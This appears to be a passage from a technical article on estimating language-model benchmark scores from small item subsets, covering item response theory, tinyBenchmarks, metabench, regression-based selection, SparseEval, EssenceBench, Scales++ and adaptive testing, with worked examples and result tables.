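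Information adds up across items, and as *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) explains, the variance of the ability estimate falls as the total rises. With enough items, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}.$$

The three answers in the example above provide 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25 units of information, so the estimate of 0.8 is very rough, with a standard error of about 1.3. A standard error of 0.3 requires about 11 units, which takes at least 45 items with a discrimination of 1, or at least 12 with a discrimination of 2.

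### What the model assumes

IRT assumes that a question's parameters are the same for the target as they were for the source models. If the target's developer trained it on some of the questions, those questions will be much easier for it than their fitted difficulties imply. IRT will then overestimate the target's ability and its score on the rest of the benchmark.

The model also assumes that answers are independent once ability is taken into account. Five questions about the same passage can violate this, because a language model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Adding up their information as if the answers were independent makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

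Item response models also assume that a few abilities, or only one, explain the results. With a single ability and positive discriminations, a language model that is more likely than another to answer a law question correctly must also be more likely to answer every chemistry question correctly. Adding abilities relaxes this restriction, but each one adds a parameter per item to estimate from the same answers. Fitting the item parameters also usually involves assuming that the source models are independent test-takers, which is doubtful when many are variants of the same model.

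Researchers applied IRT to language data before large language models appeared. In 2016, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* fitted it to answers from nearly 1,000 people per item on a sentence-reasoning task. Rodriguez and colleagues later fitted it to 161 models on SQuAD 2.0, where it ranked models more consistently from small samples than plain accuracy did.

### tinyBenchmarks: clustering items by their parameters

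Those studies used IRT to measure or rank systems. Polo and colleagues used it to estimate the full benchmark score. Their model gives each language model $l$ a list of $d$ abilities, $\theta_l$, and each item a matching list of weights, $\alpha_i$, that determine how much each ability matters for it:

$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l + \beta_i)}.$$

The term $\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l$ is a weighted sum of the abilities, and a higher $\beta_i$ makes the item harder. Suppose there are two abilities, and a model has 2 units of the first and none of the second. If an item with $\beta = 1$ depends only on the first ability, with a weight of 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. If the item depended only on the second, the chance would be 27%. With a single ability, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model with $a = \alpha$ and $b = \beta/\alpha$.

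The fitting procedure finds whatever ability dimensions explain the answers, so they have no names such as "law" or "arithmetic". Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and kept the number that gave the best predictions of answers they had held back. Each item is therefore described by at most 16 numbers.

To choose the subset, they cluster the items by these parameters using k-means, pick an anchor point from each cluster, and weight it by the cluster's share of the benchmark. They compared this with clustering the raw columns of the response matrix, which describe each item by one number per source model, or about 300 numbers in their main test. With that many numbers, items can look similar or different by chance. Using the smaller set of IRT parameters smooths out some of this noise, provided the IRT model fits.

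It also gave more even groups on MMLU, which makes the weighted average less noisy.

### Filling in the untested items

A tester can do more with the fitted model than choose items. After the target answers the subset, the performance-IRT estimator, or p-IRT, keeps the real results for the tested items and fills in a predicted probability for each of the others. Writing $S$ for the subset, the estimate is

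$$\hat Z_l^{\text{p-IRT}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in S} Y_{il} + \sum_{i \notin S}\hat p_{il}\right).$$

In the five-item example, the target's estimated ability of 0.8 gives it a 94% chance of answering the easiest item correctly and a 23% chance on the hardest. It answered two of the three tested items correctly, so its estimated full score is (2 + 0.94 + 0.23)/5, or 63%.

When a benchmark is part of a suite, the tester can estimate the abilities from answers to all the benchmarks in the suite, so a few dozen answers on each may be enough for a fairly stable estimate. However, if the tester runs 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, more than 99% of the terms in the sum are predictions. If the IRT model's predictions for the target are systematically wrong, testing a few hundred more items may barely reduce the error.

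The weighted anchor score has the opposite problem. It uses only real answers, so its errors come mostly from having so few of them, and they shrink as the subset grows. Polo and colleagues therefore combine the two in a generalised estimator, gp-IRT:

$$\hat Z_l^{\text{gp-IRT}} = \lambda\sum_{i \in S} w_i Y_{il} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat Z_l^{\text{p-IRT}}.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. Suppose the anchor score is right on average but has variance $v$, while the p-IRT estimate hardly varies but is off by a fixed bias $B$. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

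$$\lambda^2 v + (1-\lambda)^2 B^2,$$

which is smallest when

$$\lambda = \frac{B^2}{B^2+v}.$$

A noisy anchor score shifts weight to the predictions, and a large bias shifts it back to the real answers.

Neither quantity is known for a new target, so both have to be estimated from the source models. To estimate $B$, Polo and colleagues divide the source models into two groups. They fit the item parameters on one group, then use half of the items to estimate the abilities of the models in the other. Their estimate of $B$ is the average gap between those models' predicted and actual scores on the remaining half.

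For a random sample, they calculate $v$ as $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual item scores, averaged over the source models, and $n$ is the number of tested items. For anchor points they use $\sigma^2/(4n)$, assuming that anchors have half the standard error of random items.

Suppose that $\sigma^2$ is 0.20 and the typical bias is 2 percentage points. With 100 anchors, $v$ is 0.20/400, or 0.0005, and $B^2$ is 0.0004, so $\lambda$ is 0.0004/0.0009, or 0.44. If the anchor score is 68% and the p-IRT estimate is 71%, the combined estimate is 69.7%. The table shows how this changes with the number of anchors if the two estimates stay the same:

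| Anchors | Standard error of anchor score | Weight on anchor score | Combined estimate | Typical error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 points | 0.17 | 70.5% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 0.44 | 69.7% | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 1.1 points | 0.76 | 68.7% | 1.0 points |

At every size, the mixture has a smaller typical error than either estimate alone, but this depends on the assumed values. If the target is unlike the source models, the bias may be much larger than 2 points, and the formula would then give the predictions too much weight. The factor of 4 is also a default setting rather than a measured value. Yauney and colleagues found that 100 anchor points gave less accurate scores on MMLU-Pro than 100 random items, which suggests that this factor can be too high.

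### How close the estimates came

Polo and colleagues ran their main test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by Hugging Face that then covered six benchmarks with about 29,000 items. In January 2024 they downloaded the results of 395 models, excluding those that scored 30% or less on MMLU. They used three quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets. They made this split twice, once at random and once by date, with the newest models as targets.

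The average error of gp-IRT was about 2 points under either split when it used 100 of about 14,000 MMLU items. In the random split, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 targets, a model with extremely low accuracy. Thirty items from each of the six benchmarks were enough to estimate the average score across all six with an error of about 2 points.

Stratified random sampling needed more than 400 MMLU items to match gp-IRT with 100. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 open-ended prompts and uses GPT-4 as the judge, 200 random items matched 100 selected ones. Scores on that benchmark can take any value between 0 and 1, so the team converted them to passes and fails before fitting the model, using a cut-off that kept the overall average about the same.

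The split by date was a mild test of change over time, since the targets covered only about the latest three weeks of releases. In a harder version, the team used only the oldest quarter of the models as sources, so the targets covered three months. The errors were similar, but neither test included a large jump in capability. Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering hard ones, or that are much more capable than the source models. They recommended refitting periodically with newer models.

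They also tested 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. Such a model may do well on one MMLU subject and poorly on others. Anchors chosen by clustering raw correctness gave clearly less accurate estimates for these models, while anchors chosen by IRT parameters lost only a little accuracy. This is the paper's best evidence that the fitted parameters reflect something more general than which source models happened to answer the same items correctly.

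The team released ready-made subsets, including the 100-item tinyMMLU. They took its items from the run with the lowest test error among several random starts. The average errors above cover all the runs, so this choice did not affect them. But tinyMMLU's error on the test models probably understates its error on new ones, because the team used the same test models to select it.

### metabench: the most informative item at each level

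In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) chose items by their Fisher information instead of clustering them. They used the same six benchmarks but many more models, over 5,000 of which had results on all six. They doubted that Polo and colleagues could reliably fit up to 15 abilities using only 395 models, so they fitted a single ability for each benchmark.

They first removed items with almost no variation between models, items with an average accuracy above 95%, and items unrelated to the total score. They then cut each benchmark to 350 items by drawing 10,000 random subsets and keeping the one that best predicted full scores on a separate set of models. This made the IRT model easier to fit. Next they divided the range of abilities into intervals, so that weak, average and strong models each had some items suited to them. For each interval, they picked the unused item with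 the highest information, as long as it exceeded a minimum.

This left 858 of the original 28,632 items, or 3%. To convert abilities back into scores, the team fitted a flexible regression curve to the source models' results. They report the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap. It gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does. The table gives this error in percentage points for predictions from the benchmark's own items and from all six subsets together. The last column shows the lowest test error among 10,000 random subsets of the same size, for which scores were also predicted with a regression.

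| Benchmark | Items kept | Error, own items | Error, all six subsets | Best random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| MMLU | 96 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| Average score over all six | 858 | – | 0.58 | 0.80 |

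When each benchmark was used alone, the selected items had a lower error than the best of 10,000 random subsets on five of the six benchmarks. This is a demanding comparison, because a tester could not know in advance which random subset would do best. The average error was 1.74 for the best random subsets and 1.60 for the selected items, and it fell to 1.24 when all six selected subsets were used together. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining benchmarks, which works because models' scores on them are correlated. One common factor explained 79% of the variation in the six abilities, which supports the assumption that a few abilities are enough, at least for these benchmarks and models.

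The regression also greatly reduces the error. The plain average of 96 random MMLU items would have a standard error of 4.7 points for a model with 70% accuracy, far above the errors in the table. An unusually hard sample lowers most models' scores similarly, and a regression trained on thousands of models can correct for this.

Kipnis and colleagues say they halved the error of tinyBenchmarks, with a mean absolute error of 0.97 points on MMLU. The comparison is loose because they had far more source models, and their test models were a tenth of the same collection rather than newer releases. Many leaderboard users had submitted several models, and many models were fine-tuned versions of others, so some test models were probably closely related to source models.

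A small public test is also easier to memorise, so the team released a second version with different items. When they trained a small Llama model on the first version, its score rose by 7.6 points on that version, by only 1.3 points with the answer options shuffled, and by 2.0 points on the second version.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two other ways to build a fixed subset from Fisher information. The simpler method adds up each item's information over all the source models and keeps the items with the highest totals, but these items may all be most informative about the same models of middling ability. The second method adds one item at a time, always choosing the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the source models' ability estimates. It is therefore less likely to choose an item that repeats what the subset already measures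 well.

### MetaEval: using the wrong answers too

The methods described so far record only whether an answer was right or wrong. In a multiple-choice test, which wrong answer a model picks may also be informative. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses this information in a model that combines IRT with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

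It assumes that a language model either knows or does not know what it needs to answer an item. The chance that it knows follows a logistic curve in its abilities. Each answer option $k$ has a plausibility $b_k$, and knowing adds $d$ to the plausibility of the correct option. The chance of picking the correct option, $k^*$, is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{known}) = \frac{e^{b_{k^*}+d}}{e^{b_{k^*}+d}+\sum_{k \neq k^*}e^{b_k}},$$

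and the same formula with $d = 0$ applies when the model does not know. The item's discrimination is $d$. With four equally plausible options and $d = 2$, a model that knows is right 71% of the time and one that does not is right 25% of the time. If $d$ is −1, knowing reduces the chance to 11%, which again suggests a faulty or misleading item.

Wang and colleagues describe each item by its discrimination, the plausibility of its options and the abilities it requires. They cluster these descriptions and take one item from each group. Their first estimate is the average score on the chosen items, without weights for group size. For the second, they estimate the target's abilities, predict its answers to the untested items and mix the two results with a weight like the one in gp-IRT. Unlike p-IRT, this method counts each predicted answer as right or wrong, depending on which option is most likely.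 This can distort the predicted part of the score. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 items right, the method predicts 100 correct answers, whereas p-IRT predicts 60.

The team tested the method with 213 models on five benchmarks, using 80% of the models as sources. With 125 items on each of the three smaller benchmarks and 300 on each of the two larger ones, the average error was 2.7 points for the plain average and 2.3 for the mixture. The error was lowest on MMLU-Pro, at 1.2 points with 300 items (2.5% of the benchmark). For a model with 40% accuracy, the formula for random sampling gives an average error of about 2.2 points with 300 items.

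The exception was GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. With 125 of its 546 items, clustering by raw correctness had an error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the plain average over Wang and colleagues' selection. For a model with 30% accuracy, random sampling would have an average error of about 2.9 points, so their selection helped very little. GPQA has many items with negative discrimination, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models' answers to such items are close to random. If so, any model of ability could predict little about those answers.

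Ranking models on only the 20% of items with the highest discrimination gave a similar order to the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 across the five benchmarks. However, weighting every item by its discrimination changed the order of the top ten models on all five benchmarks, and moved two models by five places on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. A weighted ranking measures something different from the original score, which counts every item equally.

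## Learning the subset and the prediction rule together, or choosing from item text

Anchor points and item response theory both start from an account of how items relate to each other and derive the score estimate from it. A more direct approach is to search for the items and formula that best reproduce the source models' full scores. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is an old problem in statistics. Each source model is a data point, its full score is the quantity to predict, and each item is a feature, a measured quantity that may help predict it. Choosing the subset is then feature selection, and estimating the target's score from its answers is regression.

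Older methods also fit this description. The anchor-point method selects features by clustering and predicts with a weighted average, while metabench selects them by Fisher information and predicts with a flexible curve. Separating the two steps lets a researcher combine the items from one method with the prediction rule from another and find out which step causes the errors.

### Relevant items that do not repeat each other

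Bowyer and colleagues select items with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a technique that researchers had used in 2005 to pick out informative genes. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two items $X$ and $Y$ with right-or-wrong answers, it is

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y \in \{0,1\}} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

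where the probabilities are shares of the source models. Unrelated items have a mutual information of 0.

An item's relevance is its mutual information with the full score $Z$, and its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset $S$. The algorithm starts with the most relevant item. At each later step it adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

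$$g(i) = \frac{I(X_i, Z)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} I(X_i, X_j)}.$$

Suppose there are eight source models, four with high full scores and four with low ones, and three items to choose from:

| | Strong 1 | Strong 2 | Strong 3 | Strong 4 | Weak 1 | Weak 2 | Weak 3 | Weak 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
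| Item C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Items A and B tie for the highest relevance, at 0.55 bits. Suppose the algorithm picks A first. Item B has a redundancy of 0.95 bits with A, so its ratio of relevance to redundancy is 0.6. Item C has a relevance of 0.19 bits, but its redundancy with A is 0.05 bits, so its ratio is 3.9 and the algorithm adds it next. One weak model gets C right, but so does the strong model that fails A.

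The example treats the full score as either high or low. Real scores vary continuously, and sorting 30 models into a few bins would give poor estimates, so Bowyer and colleagues use distances instead. For each source model, they take the other models with the same result on the item, right or wrong, and find the fifth nearest in full score. Then they count all the models within that distance, whatever their result on the item. If nearly all of them had the same result, the item separates strong models from weak ones and has high relevance.

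Dividing relevance by redundancy worked better than subtracting redundancy or ignoring it. Lasso regression, which selects items and fits their weights in one step by setting most weights to zero, chose items that overlapped more. On right-or-wrong data, mRMR was orders of magnitude faster than the other serious methods and more likely to choose the same items when the source models changed.

### From answers to a score by ridge regression

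The simplest prediction rule gives each item in the subset a weight and adds them up. With 30 source models and a subset of 600 items, however, there are far more weights than data points, and infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the source models' scores exactly. Ridge regression picks one by penalising large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{l}\Big(Z_l - w_0 - \sum_{i \in S} w_i Y_{il}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2.$$

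The penalty spreads weight over similar items. If two items have identical columns and should have a total weight of 0.1, giving it all to one adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, while splitting it evenly adds 0.005. Splitting also makes the estimate less sensitive to a lucky answer on either item. Bowyer and colleagues set $\lambda$ by leaving out each source model in turn and keeping the value that best predicts the left-out scores.

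Ridge regression assumes that each correct answer adds a fixed amount to the predicted score. But passing two particular items together may be better or worse evidence of ability than the sum of the two. Kernel ridge regression can allow for this. It gives each source model $l$ a coefficient $\alpha_l$ and predicts

$$\hat Z = \sum_l \alpha_l\,(c_l + 1)^2,$$

where $c_l$ is the number of subset items that the target and source model $l$ both got right. Expanding the square shows that this is equivalent to a regression on every item and every pair of items. A subset of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, but with 30 source models the procedure solves for only 30 coefficients. Including triples of items or larger groups made predictions worse, probably because the regression then fitted noise.

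### How much each step contributes

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 448 models, and on six from a lighter version of HELM, using about 80. They chose source models from across the range of scores and used the rest as targets. With 30 source models and 5% of the items, mRMR combined with kernel ridge regression had the lowest errors and the most accurate rankings. Anchor points and gp-IRT also improved when kernel ridge regression replaced their own prediction rules on the same items.

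The table gives their results on the Open LLM Leaderboard with 30 source models and 10% of the items. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| How items were chosen | How the score was estimated | Mean absolute error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Plain average | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Anchor points | Average weighted by group size | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| Clusters of IRT parameters | gp-IRT | 1.9 | 0.80 |
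| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge regression | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| mRMR | Ridge regression | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| mRMR | Kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The formula for random sampling implies that a plain average would need about 27% of the items to get within 1.5 points, nearly three times as many as the best combination. That combination did equally well when the target models came from a family, such as Qwen or Llama, with no members among the source models.

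With only 15 source models, gp-IRT replaced mRMR as the method with the lowest errors, though its rankings were still less accurate than mRMR's. With so few models, an item can look relevant by chance. If every answer were a coin flip, the chance that the eight strongest of 15 models all pass an item and the other seven all fail it would be 1 in 32,768. A benchmark of 12,000 such items would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one that splits the models this way. With 30 models, that chance would fall to about 1 in 90,000. The advantage of regression over the older prediction rules also shrinks as the subset grows relative to the number of source models.

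Regression also introduces bias by pulling estimates towards the middle. It overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, which testers often most want to measure accurately.

The choice of method also depends on how the benchmark scores answers. On summarisation tasks, where an answer can earn any score between 0 and 1, mRMR did not consistently outperform the best of 10,000 random subsets. On coding tasks, the team chose items using pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and then predicted pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Anchor points with a refitted regression did best for subsets of 10% and 15%. Many of the items that mRMR selects are of medium difficulty with one attempt but easy with 64. The items useful for predicting pass@64 are ones that look almost impossible with one attempt, since an item that a model solves 2% of the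 time on one attempt has a pass@64 of 73%.

### SparseEval: swapping anchors to reduce the remaining error

With thousands of source models instead of 30, a tester can fit a more flexible prediction rule. SparseEval, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, trains a small neural network to predict a model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to the anchor questions, then uses the network's errors to improve the choice of anchors.

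SparseEval starts with anchors from k-means clustering or a random draw, whichever works better on a set of validation models. After training the network, it computes the error $e_l$ for each source model, which is positive if the network overestimates that model's score. Each unused item $i$ then gets a Candidate Importance Score,

$$\text{CIS}_i = \Big|\sum_l s_{il}\,e_l\Big|,$$

where $s_{il}$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the network's errors for four source models are +2, +1, −1 and −2 points. If the two overestimated models fail an item and the two underestimated ones pass it, the sum is −2 − 1 − 1 − 2, for a score of 6. If only the first and third models pass, the score is 2. The former item would help correct the network's errors, so it is the better candidate.

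SparseEval also gives each current anchor an importance score, which measures how much the network's error would change if the answers to that anchor changed slightly. This score is the gradient of the error, which neural-network software already computes during training. SparseEval swaps the least important anchor for the best candidate and retrains the network, repeating this until it has made ten swaps. It can therefore replace at most half of a set of 20 anchors, or a tenth of a set of 100.

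Zhang and colleagues held out 200 of their roughly 5,000 models for validation and testing. They also trained the network on randomly chosen items, which lets readers separate the effect of the prediction rule from that of the selection. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | gp-IRT, 20 items | Network on random items, 20 | SparseEval, 20 | gp-IRT, 100 items | Network on random items, 100 | SparseEval, 100 |
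|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| WinoGrande | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the improvement over gp-IRT comes from the prediction rule. With 100 items, the network cut the average error from gp-IRT's 2.1 points to 1.3, even though its items were random and gp-IRT's were not. Careful selection lowered the error only a little further, to 1.1. Selection mattered more with 20 items, where it reduced the error by 0.8 points. The swaps added little to a good starting set. On HellaSwag with 100 items, k-means anchors had an error of 0.77 without any swaps, slightly lower than the 0.83 after swapping.

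One reason for the gain is that a learned rule can use weights that clustering cannot produce. Clustering weights reflect group size, so they are always positive, but when Zhang and colleagues fitted a plain weighted sum instead of a network, some of the weights were negative. A learned rule also needs a lot of training data. On HellaSwag, SparseEval kept its error below 1 point with a fifth of the training data, but that is still about 1,000 models. When the team left the DeepSeek family out of training, SparseEval's error on the family's 13 models averaged 2.1 points, with a maximum of 4.6, while gp-IRT's averaged 2.7.

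### EssenceBench and the "200 times less data" headline

EssenceBench, proposed in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), searches many subsets at once, whereas SparseEval improves one subset step by step. It first removes near-duplicate questions, which it detects from both their text and the pattern of right and wrong answers. For example, two GSM8K questions are about the same three lockers with the same size ratios but start from different ends. Models got similar results on another pair, although one question is about silver and gold coins and the other is about marks in a history test.

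A genetic algorithm then searches for good combinations of the remaining items. It starts with random subsets and rates each by how well a curve fitted to its scores predicts the full scores of validation models. Higher-rated subsets are more likely to become parents. A new subset takes each item from one of two parents at random, a few items change by chance, and the algorithm adds or removes items to restore the right number.

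After many generations, another model estimates how much each item contributes to the predictions of the best subsets. EssenceBench runs the search again within three pools of items: high contributors, low contributors and a random selection. It keeps the pool that gives the lowest error and repeats the process. The low and random pools are included because they may contain useful items that the earlier search missed.

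According to the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 50 of HellaSwag's 10,000 items keep 95% of models within 5% of their true rank. The detailed results in the 2025 version are weaker. With 50 items, only 26% of models stayed within 1% of their true rank, 74% within 5% and 95% within 10%. Keeping 95% of models within 5% took 150 items, which is still 67 times fewer than the full set. Even that is a loose standard, since a 5% shift is 25 places on a leaderboard of 500 models.

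"200 times less data" is the size of the benchmark divided by the size of the subset, so the figure would be the same for 50 random items. The EssenceBench results allow a fairer comparison with random items, using an equally good prediction rule for both. On HellaSwag, 250 selected items and 400 random ones both had a root mean squared error of 0.89 points. On GSM8K, 150 selected items and 450 random ones both had an error of 1.15 points. The search therefore reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 1.6 on HellaSwag and 3 on GSM8K. The benefit was even smaller with 50 items on HellaSwag, where the error was 2.26 points for selected items and 2.57 for random ones.

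*DISCO*, which Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues published in 2025, concentrates on items where models disagree. With right-or-wrong scores, these would be the same high-variance items that a discriminating subset keeps. As Bowyer and colleagues note, DISCO uses the probabilities that models assign to the possible answers, which give more detail than right-or-wrong scores. If two models both answer correctly, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.4, only the probabilities show the difference. Such a method is harder to apply to closed models whose developers do not release these probabilities.

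### Choosing items when no model has taken the test

A public leaderboard had already run the 5,000 models behind these results, so the researchers did not have to. A new benchmark or a company's private one has no response matrix. To create one, someone has to run a set of source models on every item, which is the work a subset is meant to avoid.

*Scales++* gives a simple formula for the total cost. If preparing the subset takes $\ell$ calls to a language model for each of $N$ items, and the tester then runs $k$ items on each of $m$ target models, the number of calls is

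$$\text{Cost}(m) = km + \ell N.$$

Running every item on all $m$ targets would take $mN$ calls. When $k$ is much smaller than $N$, a subset therefore saves calls only if there are more than $\ell$ targets. With 300 source models, it saves calls only from the 301st target. A random subset needs no source models ($\ell = 0$), so it saves calls from the first target.

Scales++ reduces $\ell$ to 16 by having GPT-4o rate what each item demands of a test-taker. The 16 scales cover skills such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation, and knowledge of fields such as social science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and has a written description and examples for every level. On the attention scale, "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" is level 0, while finding ten blue suitcases in a live video of a busy airport is level 4.

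Scales++ compresses the 16 ratings to three dimensions, clusters the items with k-means and selects the item nearest to each centre. It first estimates the full score by averaging the target model's results on these items, weighted by cluster size. For a second estimate, it fits a logistic curve for each scale to the target model's answers, showing how the chance of success falls as the demand rises, and averages the 16 curves' predictions for each untested item. It then combines the two estimates using the same kind of bias-and-variance weight as gp-IRT. None of these steps needs results from other models.

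The set-up takes about 18 times fewer calls than running 300 source models, and by the formula it saves calls overall from the 17th target onward. These figures count all calls as equal, which somewhat overstates the savings, because rating an item involves a long rubric and written reasoning, while answering a multiple-choice question can take a single letter. Rating the 28,659 items of the old Open LLM Leaderboard took a week. A faster version, Scales++ Lite, trains a small network to predict GPT-4o's ratings from an open model's internal representation of each item. It rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

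The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, on the 95 newest of 395 models. The other 300 served as source models for gp-IRT.

| Share of items | Number of items | Random, stratified by benchmark | gp-IRT | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | About 70 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | About 140 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | About 290 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
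| 2% | About 570 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ did as well as or better than gp-IRT at every size without using any earlier results. Its advantage over random items is much less certain. With about 70 items it was 1 point ahead, but the random subsets' error had a standard error of 0.5 points at that size. From 140 items on, the two were nearly equal. Within single benchmarks, a random 2% of items did better than Scales++ on four of the six benchmarks, though often by less than the noise. The ratings separate a maths problem from a history question more easily than one maths problem from another, and only 52% of GSM8K items had a unique set of ratings.

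Humanity's Last Exam provided a more realistic test, because no public response matrix existed for it. The team ran six models on the full exam, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random items. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2. The gain at 1% is substantial, but it was measured on only six models. The team also released the best-performing subsets as tinyHLE. Because they chose these subsets using the same six models, the errors on new models will probably be higher.

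### Clustering the text itself

An approach that takes even less work is to skip the ratings and group questions by the similarity of their text. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with related meanings get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm then groups the questions whose lists are similar.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, did this for a benchmark of 109,043 questions about mobile-network standards. They first trained a small Qwen model on half a million questions and answers from the same field, then used its internal representations as embeddings. They grouped the benchmark into 100 clusters, split each cluster into five bands by distance from its centre, and sampled 10% of each band. Sampling from every band ensures that the subset contains unusual questions as well as typical ones. The method would have kept 20–30%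 of the questions if the clusters had been less compact.

On five models, scores from the subset of about 10,900 questions differed from the full scores by 0.7 points on average. For a model with 60% accuracy, a plain random draw of that size would miss by only about 0.4 points on average. Sampling the same share of every cluster should be at least as accurate, so the larger errors may be bad luck in a single draw. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that the clusters helped.

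Song and colleagues report much larger errors for a baseline, which they describe in one place as random sampling and in another as clustering with embeddings from the untrained Qwen model. The baseline overestimated one model's score by 6.4 points. This is about 15 times the standard error of a random draw, so the second description is more plausible. If it is right, clustering with poor embeddings did far worse than choosing questions at random.

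That would agree with Vivek and colleagues' finding that similar wording is a poor predictor of similar results. Scales++ avoids part of this problem by comparing what questions require instead of how they are worded, which may be why it showed some benefit at the smallest sizes.

If a tester picks the question nearest the centre of each cluster, the subset consists of typical questions, and the score will be biased whenever models find typical questions easier or harder than unusual ones. Drawing questions at random from each cluster, in proportion to its size, avoids this bias even if the clusters are meaningless. A tester with a new benchmark can therefore group questions by text or ratings for stratified sampling at little risk.

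## Adaptive testing: choosing the next item from the last answer

A subset fixed in advance has to suit every model that takes it. If it contains easy items for weak models and hard items for strong ones, each model spends much of the test on items it is almost certain to pass or fail. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. Nursing and medical licensing exams test people this way.

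The tester starts with an item bank, a collection of items whose difficulty and discrimination are known from fitting an item response model to earlier results. The first ability estimate is usually 0, the average ability of the test-takers used for the fitting. The software picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate, the language model answers it, and the software re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far. This repeats until the model has answered a set number of items or the standard error of the estimate falls below a chosen value.

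### Four steps with a small item bank

Here is an invented bank of eight items:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Discrimination | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After a single correct answer, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite, because a higher ability always makes a correct answer more likely. Adaptive tests therefore add a prior assumption, usually that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable ability is then the one at which

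$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(y_i - p_i(\theta)\big) = \theta.$$

Without the prior, the right-hand side would be 0. The prior pulls the estimate towards the average, and its influence fades as answers accumulate. Suppose a model gets its first three items right and the fourth wrong:

| Step | Estimate before | Item chosen | Chance of a correct answer | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
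| 1 | 0 | C | 50% | Right | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.49 | E | 46% | Right | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | F | 46% | Right | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.24 | G | 40% | Wrong | 1.03 | 0.73 |

Each correct answer raises the ability estimate and leads to a harder item, and each wrong answer does the opposite. With enough items, the test settles at the difficulty where the model passes about half of them. Item A would have been almost useless here, because a model with an ability of 1.03 has a 99% chance of passing it.

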